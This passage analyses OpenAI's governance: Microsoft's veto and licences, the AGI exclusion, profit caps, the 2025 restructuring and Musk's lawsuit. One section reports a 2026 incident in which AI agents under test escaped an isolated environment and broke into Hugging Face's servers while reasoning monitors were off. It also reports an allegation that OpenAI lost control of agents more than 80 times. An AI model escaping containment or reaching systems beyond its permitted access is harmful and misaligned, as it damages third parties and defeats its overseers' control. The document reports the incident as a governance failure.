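The difference mattered to OpenAI because it could pay researchers with cash but not with cloud credit. It mattered less to Microsoft. OpenAI had spent 59 percent of its 2018 budget on cloud computing. If it spent the same share of Microsoft's $1 billion in cash on Azure, $590 million would return to Microsoft as revenue not subject to the profit cap.

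GeekWire reports that Microsoft and OpenAI built their first AI supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2.

### Microsoft's veto

Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority". But under the partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that GeekWire describes. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the money, so none of these decisions could pass without its consent.

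Microsoft could therefore block a merger with a safer rival, which OpenAI had said in March it was willing to make. Payouts also now needed approval from both Microsoft and the directors without financial stakes.

Microsoft could veto certain decisions, but it could not order OpenAI to launch a product, publish less or pay a dividend, and the nonprofit could still withhold a model. Microsoft's listed rights gave it less control over daily work than the investor had in the IRS's example of a hospital that lost its tax exemption. Michael Wetter, who led Microsoft's corporate development, testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval. That is only modest reassurance, because a board is unlikely to propose something it expects its main investor to block.

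Brockman also told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. One director could not have decided much on a board of eight or nine, but would have heard the others' discussions, including any plan to resist Microsoft.

Reid Hoffman was already a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, so he owed duties to both sides of the investment deal. Altman wrote in 2022 that Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules did not mention a seat on an investor's board.

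### Karen Hao's report

On 17 February 2020, MIT Technology Review published the first detailed account of life inside the new company, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days in OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. She concluded that competition and the growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding principles of openness and cooperation.

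Hao's main example of secrecy was OpenAI's next large project, a system that would learn from images, text and other data using enormous amounts of computation. OpenAI did not let its interns attend the staff meeting where it announced the project. She also reported that the creation of OpenAI LP had worried some employees. The leadership responded with an internal list of questions and answers. One question was whether employees could trust OpenAI, and the leadership answered yes and added a paragraph of explanation.

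OpenAI had also tied pay to the Charter. An internal table of job levels listed what OpenAI expected of staff in engineering and research, and how far they should have absorbed the mission. Junior employees had to understand the Charter, those higher up had to keep their team's projects consistent with it, and the most senior had to improve it and hold colleagues to it.

This was one of the few ways the Charter directly affected individual employees, and a supporter could see it as evidence that OpenAI took its principles seriously. However, it let managers judge a colleague's commitment and reward it with money. An employee who thought the Microsoft deal violated the Charter might have hesitated to say so to the person deciding their pay.

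Hao reported that Altman had privately shared a plan for 2020 with staff, telling them that OpenAI had to make money in order to do research, not the other way around. The leadership regarded this as a hard but necessary compromise because it had not found donors rich enough to pay for the work. In 2019 Altman had told an audience that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue.

Many of Hao's sources were anonymous, and unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk to her, so her account of the mood at OpenAI is less certain than her account of its documents. She also had few earlier reports from inside OpenAI to compare with her own. This makes it hard to tell how much of the secrecy came from the new company and how much came from safety concerns, which OpenAI had already given in 2018 as a reason to publish less.

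Altman responded to Hao's article in an email to staff, which she described in 2025 in *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*. He considered the article bad for OpenAI but not catastrophic, and thought her criticism that OpenAI's public image did not match its conduct was fair. He proposed changing what OpenAI told the public, but defended the new structure and greater confidentiality as necessary adaptations. The leak of internal documents troubled him most. He also suggested that OpenAI could present its upcoming programming interface as a way to be open and share benefits.

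### The first commercial product

OpenAI released that interface, which it called "the API", on 11 June 2020. An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over the internet. A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers, and GPT-3 or a related model returned a continuation. A company could use the API to build a search tool or a chatbot without having its own model. Early users had free access during a trial, and OpenAI began charging later that year.

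The release came fifteen months after OpenAI said it expected to create the most value, for the time being, by developing technologies and "not commercial products". Releasing a product is harder to reconcile with the July 2019 announcement, made less than a year earlier. In that announcement, OpenAI called a product "the most obvious way to cover costs", but rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license technology through Microsoft instead.

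OpenAI openly called the API a commercial product and said it would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The release departed from a stated plan but did not break a commitment, since OpenAI had not promised to avoid products permanently. The API also arguably changed OpenAI's focus less than most products would have, because it gave customers access to the general models that researchers were already developing and left customers to build the finished applications.

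A company with paying customers has to keep its service running, answer complaints and decide which uses to allow. The API also affected what OpenAI published. OpenAI had eventually released the full GPT-2 model for anyone to download, but it kept GPT-3 on its own computers. It argued that this made misuse easier to stop and that few people could run such a large model themselves. Both reasons are plausible, but withholding the model also let OpenAI charge for access to it.

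In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the model through the API, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into its products.

Musk wrote on Twitter that the licence seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This overstated the contract's terms, because OpenAI could still sell access to others and refuse to license later models. But Microsoft took the charge seriously. At an October 2020 meeting, its executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order.

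### The AGI exclusion

OpenAI's main protection against such ownership was a limit on what it could license. Its July 2019 announcement offered Microsoft only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's press release from the same day referred to "new AI technologies" and did not mention the limit. As OpenAI later explained the arrangement on its page *Our structure*, it worked like this:

1. OpenAI builds a model that falls short of AGI and may license it to Microsoft.
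2. OpenAI builds a more capable system, and the nonprofit's board decides whether it is AGI.
3. If the board decides that it is, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms do not cover the system. Microsoft keeps its rights to the earlier models.
4. Microsoft remains an investor, so it can still receive a share of what AGI earns, up to its cap.

The July 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the 2026 trial. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The descriptions of the board's role come from later documents, so the 2019 contract may have been less explicit about who decided.

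The exclusion protected the mission by keeping the most powerful technology under the control of a charity whose beneficiaries were the public, and by preventing Microsoft from making profits from AGI that the profit cap didn't cover. If Microsoft could have sold AGI to its own customers and earned $50 billion a year from it, the $20 billion cap would not have applied to that money.

However, the exclusion had no effect until AGI existed. Microsoft could sell a system that transformed several industries but still fell short of the definition of AGI.

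The definition came almost word for word from the Charter, and it is too vague for a contract. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. A system that did all office work better than people but could not do physical work might meet the definition on one of these measures and not on another. The contract also has "a" system where the Charter has "systems", so Microsoft could have argued that a single system had to do most of the work, and that a collection of specialised systems that did it together would not count.

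Both sides also had a financial interest in whether OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. A declaration would free OpenAI to sell its best system without Microsoft, so Microsoft had reason to want the declaration delayed as long as possible. The directors who made the decision might have no personal stake, but the charity they served would gain. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that with so much money at stake, a theoretical debate was almost certain to become a contractual dispute.

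This gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations even if the board never used the clause. Building products on OpenAI's models was risky for Microsoft because a vote might cut it off from the next one, so it had reason to offer something in return for removing that risk. By 2025 the dispute had begun to affect OpenAI's research. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarises a WIRED report about an unpublished OpenAI paper on AGI that could complicate the talks.

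### How the exclusion ended

The companies had already changed the test for AGI by then. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the companies' 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion.

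The new test was easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", although someone would still have had to judge what a system could earn in future. It also reversed the purpose of the exclusion, which in 2019 was supposed to put the mission ahead of Microsoft's commercial interests once AGI arrived. Under the 2023 definition, a system did not count as AGI until it could earn enough to pay investors everything they were due. Microsoft's licence would still have covered a dangerous system that outperformed people at most work but had little prospect of profit.

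In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft wanted secure access to future models. OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement on 28 October in which Microsoft supported the restructuring and received rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

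Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. But it would keep the models themselves, which the 2019 exclusion was meant to prevent.

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft announced another change to the agreement. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

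Willison took the last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously called it an "apparent reference" to the clause. GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause, which could have cut Microsoft off. The announcement did not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so those rights may still depend on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now depend on the date, so if OpenAI builds a system in 2030 that meets the 2019 definition of AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to it.

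## How the 2019 terms were changed, 2021–2026

OpenAI changed the profit cap several times after 2021. On 28 October 2025, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The conversion ended the caps and the nonprofit's claim on profits above them, and narrowed both the board's control and the duty to put the mission first.

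### The profit cap

New investors at first got lower limits, which Altman said in 2021 were in the "single digits". But the total of all the partners' limits kept growing.

Microsoft's next large investment, in early 2023, was many times bigger than its first. Fortune reported that January how the partners would then divide profits:

1. The first investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its own $13 billion.
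3. Microsoft takes 49 percent until it has made a further $92 billion. Other investors and employees take another 49 percent until they have made about $150 billion.
4. The nonprofit gets everything after that.

Microsoft's limit is about eight times its investment, which fits Altman's remark. But the total ahead of the nonprofit was about $255 billion, nearly seven times the investors' limits in the summer of 2019. In the third step, the nonprofit was to receive 2 percent until the partners reached their limits. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a November 2023 Reuters report that also put the nonprofit's stake at 2 percent.

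According to press reports, the caps were then due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though it is unclear which investors this covered. The table shows the increase applied to a first-round cap and to a cap of eight times the investment.

| Cap in 2025 | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 249 times | 619 times | 3,834 times |
| 8 times | 20 times | 50 times | 307 times |

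Unlike a fixed cap, one that rises by 20 percent a year does not become stricter with time. An investor who has already reached the limit can still earn 20 percent a year, about twice the long-run return on American shares. There would be an excess for the nonprofit only if the company kept growing faster than that. If a company and its partners' limits were both worth $1 trillion in 2025, and the company grew by 15 percent a year, it would be worth about $4 trillion after ten years. Fixed limits would entitle the nonprofit to about $3 trillion of this, but limits that rose by 20 percent a year would have reached $6.2 trillion and left it no excess.

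The increase lasted less than a year. Under a December 2024 restructuring plan, investors were to receive ordinary shares, which have no cap, and Altman confirmed in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He told Fortune (2025) that a public benefit corporation was a "more understandable structure" for a company of OpenAI's size. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that investors were already familiar with public benefit corporations.

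Altman's point about competition is reasonable. The cap was a safeguard against one company collecting most of the gains from AGI, and it would rarely take effect if rivals kept profits down. But investors would then gain little from removing it. By OpenAI's account, investors had made their funding conditional on changes to the structure, so at least some of them probably thought the cap might cost them money.

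### The board's control

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It did not need or ask for the investors' consent. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and most of the roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Some investors considered suing, Reuters reported, though the agreements they had signed gave them few grounds. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

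The legal terms worked as OpenAI had written them, since no investor or court overruled the board. But the directors could not make anyone work for a new chief executive, and many employees held interests that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. The board could have kept control of the company, but few employees would have stayed.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan, the new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder, with a stake that the press put at about $30 billion. The attorneys general would have lost most of their power over the business.

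OpenAI reversed this part of the plan on 5 May 2025, saying it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, credits the "engagement and prompting" of the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights can protect a mission from shareholders, but they also protect the people already in charge, which may have given OpenAI's managers a further motive for the reversal.

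| | 2019 terms | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board, through the general partner | The new company's board | The new company's board |
| Who appoints that board | The nonprofit's directors elect one another | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
| Who can remove its members | The nonprofit's directors | Shareholders | The nonprofit, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote |
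| Can the nonprofit stop a release? | Yes | No | Yes, through a safety committee |

The Foundation holds special shares, called Class N, that let it appoint the company's directors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, a power investors in OpenAI LP did not have, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require about 90 percent of the shares the Foundation does not own, including Microsoft's.

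The Foundation's most direct power is over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions, up to "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors. These terms come from the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained nearly identical ones.

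On other matters the Foundation can no longer give the company orders. In 2019 the nonprofit's board could have told OpenAI LP to cut its prices or leave a market. The Foundation's eleven directors would now have to persuade the company's board or replace it, and nine of them also sit on that board. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors put the company first, the power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless".

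The rules on conflicts of interest changed as well. California's memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but the board decides who is independent. The memorandum does not repeat the 2019 limits on voting by directors with financial stakes.

### The claim on excess profits

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The nonprofit will receive these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which is equivalent to growth of about 17 percent a year.

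OpenAI argued that the exchange gave the charity a large fortune it could use. In September 2025 OpenAI said the stake would exceed $100 billion and grow with the company, and that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. The charity had begun 2025 with only about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, more than any other American charity. A claim on profits above the caps might have paid nothing for decades, and it would never have paid anything if OpenAI lost to its competitors.

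Not For Private Gain called it unlikely that the shares and the warrant were worth as much as what the nonprofit gave up. It could not give a figure for the difference because OpenAI had not disclosed the current caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The table is based on OpenAI eventually paying out its whole value, with the nonprofit getting 2 percent until the partners reach their limits and everything afterwards. Those limits might still total about $250 billion, close to the 2023 figure, or later funding rounds and yearly increases might have raised them to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the warrant and any later share sales that would dilute the 26 percent.

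| OpenAI's value | Old claim, limits of $250 billion | Old claim, limits of $1 trillion | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the limits total *C*, the old claim is worth more than the shares once the company's value passes *C*/0.74. That threshold is about $340 billion if the limits total $250 billion, and about $1.35 trillion if they total $1 trillion. OpenAI was already worth more than the lower threshold when it made the exchange.

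Even with the higher limits, if the two values in the table are the only possible outcomes, the old claim is worth more on average whenever the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is above about 2 percent. At the $30.9 trillion valuation based on Korinek's assumptions, the nonprofit would have given up about $22 trillion. Critics who called the exchange a historic theft had outcomes like this in mind.

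These figures make the old claim look more valuable than it was, because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that OpenAI would have grown just as large with the caps in place, although it said it could not raise enough money on those terms. The second is that the caps would have held, but the old claim was easier to erode quietly than a fixed share of the company. The nonprofit was last in line to be paid, and its board had already agreed to terms that pushed it further back.

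Before accepting the deal, both attorneys general hired their own financial advisers, who confirmed that it was fair to the nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions that ensured "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". However, his memorandum makes his acceptance conditional on the accuracy of information from OpenAI, including its representation that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

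The warrant also gives the Foundation a new incentive to take risks, because it pays nothing if the share price rises ninefold and a good deal if it rises twentyfold. The Foundation's own committee decides whether a risky model goes on sale. Not For Private Gain warned that this arrangement could favour speed when the public needed caution. The old terms had also given the nonprofit a financial reason to take risks.

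### The duty to the mission

The 2019 terms required OpenAI LP to put the mission before profit in every decision. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two, and, according to The Fletcher School, the board decides how to weigh them.

The attorneys general restored the stronger duty for safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' money. This is stricter than the 2019 wording, which put profit second but did not forbid directors to consider it. For example, if tests suggested that a model ready for sale could help criminals break into hospitals' computers, the directors could not count the lost sales as a reason to release it. But they could weigh the mission against profit when deciding whether to offer the same model cheaply in poor countries or to lobby against a new law.

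It therefore matters which kind a decision is, but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". A September 2024 board document that sets out some of the committee's powers is also not public. A decision to lobby against a safety law could be of either kind.

In 2019 OpenAI wrote the Charter into its contracts with investors and employees. Under California's memorandum, the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. 80,000 Hours therefore goes too far in describing the Charter, including that promise, as still binding.

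Critics also noticed that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that without any mention of safety it would "be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". But the governing documents still mention safety. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which the attorneys general required it to keep, refers to efforts to "safely develop" AGI, and the company's own certificate contains the safety duty. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also say they work for humanity's benefit, as Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, so the wording of a mission matters less than who can enforce it.

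Enforcement improved in some respects. The attorneys general had no contract with OpenAI in 2019. California now has one that ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it changes the mission or reduces the Foundation's rights, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue if directors neglect the public benefit, but only if they hold at least 2 percent of the company, a stake worth $10 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, holders of $2 million worth will be able to sue.

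### The first year under the new terms

Not For Private Gain (2026), written by critics of the restructuring, checked OpenAI against twenty of its commitments that September and marked only three as possibly broken.

| Assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

"Presumed" usually meant that nobody outside OpenAI could check. For example, the assessors could not find out whether the safety committee had received its promised contractual right to approve the company's actions.

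Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff to help them supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which gave the Foundation the final say on safety.

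The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running. The assessors therefore listed the duty to consider only the mission as potentially broken. The incident is good evidence of poor supervision, but it does not show that directors put profit first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the directors or the safety committee had heard before the attack.

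OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It met that deadline on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

The same assessment lists directors' interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company that OpenAI's founders had considered merging with in 2017. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, all owned shares in Cerebras. The 2019 rules would not have prevented this, since they covered only stakes in OpenAI LP. The new standard of independence covers any relationship that could compromise a director's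 judgment, but the company's board applies it to its own members.

OpenAI also has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first report was not yet due in September 2026, and OpenAI had not published it.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give investigators detailed information. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

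Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that no charity oversees. He named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to supervise.

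## The legal dispute over the 2019 change

Musk attacked the creation of OpenAI LP in his 2024 lawsuit, and in April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders criticised it in a petition to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. They argued that OpenAI had taken property meant for the public and used it to benefit private investors.

### What a charitable trust requires

A charitable trust requires whoever holds the property to use it only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. California courts apply this duty to everything a charitable corporation owns. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), the state's Supreme Court treated a charity's assets as if a donor had expressly limited them to the charity's declared purposes. California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin cited the same duty in December 2024, when he asked OpenAI how it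 planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025).

The duty protects the charity's purpose, so a charity may sell a building at a fair price and spend the money on its work, but it may not give the building to its directors. The dispute over the 2019 change therefore depends on whether OpenAI Nonprofit received fair value for its technology and staff and could still pursue its purpose afterwards.

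OpenAI's 2015 certificate, which was still in force in March 2019, helps OpenAI on the second point. It stated that the charity's purpose was "to provide funding for" AI research and development, so the charity did not have to employ the researchers itself. The certificate also prohibited any of the charity's income or assets from benefiting "any private person", which is harder to reconcile with a company built to pay investors. But a charity benefits private people whenever it pays a salary or buys a computer, so the clause cannot rule out every deal in which someone else gains, and whether it rules out this one again depends largely on the price.

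### The 2025 petition and OpenAI's reply

The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists what the charity had by 2019, including its staff, donations, GPT-2, the Dota 2 program and OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for testing programs that learn by trial and error. The petitioners argued that all of this was irrevocably dedicated to charity.

Even so, they called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable". They thought the transfer avoided "clear impermissibility" only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, as the courts had required in the *Redlands* and *St. David's* hospital cases. But they found the terms "highly questionable" and the 100-times cap "preposterously high", and they asked Bonta to find out whether the nonprofit had negotiated at arm's length.

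They also complained that the charity carried the risks while investors were safe from them. This is wrong about the first investors, who supplied the cash and could lose all of it. It would be fairer to complain that the charity put in nearly everything it had and would be paid last.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May 2025 that the nonprofit had exchanged its assets for a capped stake in OpenAI LP worth the assets' fair market value, in addition to its claim on all returns above the caps. The nonprofit's board had obtained an independent valuation. On this account, the charity's assets changed form in 2019 but were not diverted from their purpose.

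The lawyers also argued that the cases the petitioners had cited were different from OpenAI's. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit had allegedly handed its assets to its own members for nothing. Another case concerned telemarketers who raised money for charities under false pretences. The distinctions are fair, because neither charity had received a stake in a business in return. But OpenAI's answer depends on the valuation being sound, and the letter gives no figure for it.

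The lawyers also compared OpenAI with Mozilla, another charity that controls a company, but Mozilla has no outside investors to pay.

The petitioners also argued that California law required OpenAI to report the transfer to the Attorney General. OpenAI replied that it had, citing a filing of 30 November 2020, twenty months after the announcement. The law they cited requires notice before a charity disposes of substantially all its assets, so a later filing would not satisfy it. OpenAI, which was formed in Delaware, might have argued that the requirement covers only charities formed in California. Whether or not it was required, advance notice would have let the Attorney General examine the price before the deal went through.

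### Objections to later deals

Most of the petition concerns events after 2019. Someone who thought the original partnership was lawful could still agree with these objections.

| Event | Objection | OpenAI's reply in its letter |
|---|---|---|
| New statement of the charity's purpose, April 2020 | Earlier gifts, and the technology they paid for, remained tied to the open-source goal | None |
| Microsoft's larger investments, 2021–2023 | Investors would take nearly all the profits for years | The companies negotiated at arm's length, and Microsoft never controlled OpenAI |
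| Altman's return, November 2023 | Investors and staff overruled the nonprofit's board | Employees' support for Altman was sincere, and OpenAI has since strengthened the board |
| Restructuring plan, December 2024 | The nonprofit would lose control | The nonprofit will keep control |

The first objection has some legal basis, because under *Pacific Home* a charity cannot take money given for one purpose and use it for another. But the certificate's open-source promise was weak. The petitioners wrote that OpenAI dropped the promise "immediately after" its partnership with Microsoft began, but the two events were nine months apart.

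Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta fifteen months before the petition, asking him to consider dissolving the nonprofit. It based its request on the events of November 2023, which it said suggested that the company now controlled the charity. It did not object to the 2019 terms. It counted the nonprofit's control of the company and the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps among the charitable assets that Bonta should protect.

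By then some of OpenAI's critics were defending the 2019 structure against what came later. OpenAI used this to its advantage in its letter by quoting a court brief in which former employees who supported Musk's lawsuit called the structure a "fundamental safeguard".

### Musk's claim

Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. He wrote that Musk had not shown how joining it would benefit the public, and that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

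A donor can attach conditions to a gift, and Musk based his case at trial on the argument that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust with a specific mission. His evidence included text messages from 2015, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit.

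OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no evidence showed any restriction on Musk's gifts or any commitment to remain a nonprofit. She said Musk's theory was that the gifts came with "specific strings" strong enough to last forever, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The 2015 messages give her argument some support. Musk wanted to talk about governance but did not name a condition, and Altman described a plan without promising never to change it. Musk also took part in the 2017 talks about a for-profit company, which makes it harder to believe that his gifts ruled one out.

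Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion in 2026. Molo answered that a bank robber who takes $1 million cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. In both comparisons, Molo assumed that the charity was not properly paid, which he had to prove. But the stake's later value also does not prove that the nonprofit received a fair price in 2019.

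Musk asked for up to $134 billion in damages to be paid to the nonprofit. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed up to that amount of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The maximum is about 3,500 times what Musk gave, while the first investors in OpenAI LP could receive at most 100 times their money. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the 2025 conversion.

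### The time limit

Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024. According to FindLaw, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, a claim that someone must give up gains it would be unfair to keep. Musk also claimed that Microsoft had helped with the breach. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off date for each of the three claims.

Under the discovery rule, the limitations period runs from when the plaintiff knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, enough to sue, which may be later than the day of the alleged breach. OpenAI therefore only had to show that, before the cut-off, Musk knew facts that would have made a reasonable person suspicious, not that he understood everything about the partnership.

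| Date | Event | Use in the argument over timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk ends his quarterly gifts of $5 million | OpenAI argued that it had spent his money years before the cut-off |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the term sheet | Musk admitted receiving it |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | Anyone could read about the new company and its 100-times cap |
| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | Musk conceded that he knew of it |
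| 2020 | Musk stops paying OpenAI's office rent | His last support for the charity also came before the cut-off |
| September 2020 | Musk tweets that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | OpenAI's evidence that he was already suspicious |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of trust** | |
| **14 November 2021** | **Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft** | |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** | |
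| Late 2022 | Musk concludes, by his account, that his co-founders have broken the trust | All three claims would be in time |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues | |

Musk replied that the early events had not alarmed him because Altman kept reassuring him. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) collects the testimony. Musk said that after the September 2020 tweet, Altman texted him that OpenAI was "staying on the mission as a non-profit". Asked about the term sheet, Musk testified that "if you've got a capped profit situation, it hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal".

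Musk says the breach became clear, or was completed, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The Daily Journal reports his argument that this deal removed the profit caps. The caps lasted until October 2025, but Musk's lawyers also pointed out that Microsoft's stake was to grow by 20 percent a year, which would have made its limit much looser. Musk can reasonably argue that a partnership can be acceptable on one set of terms and a breach of trust on another.

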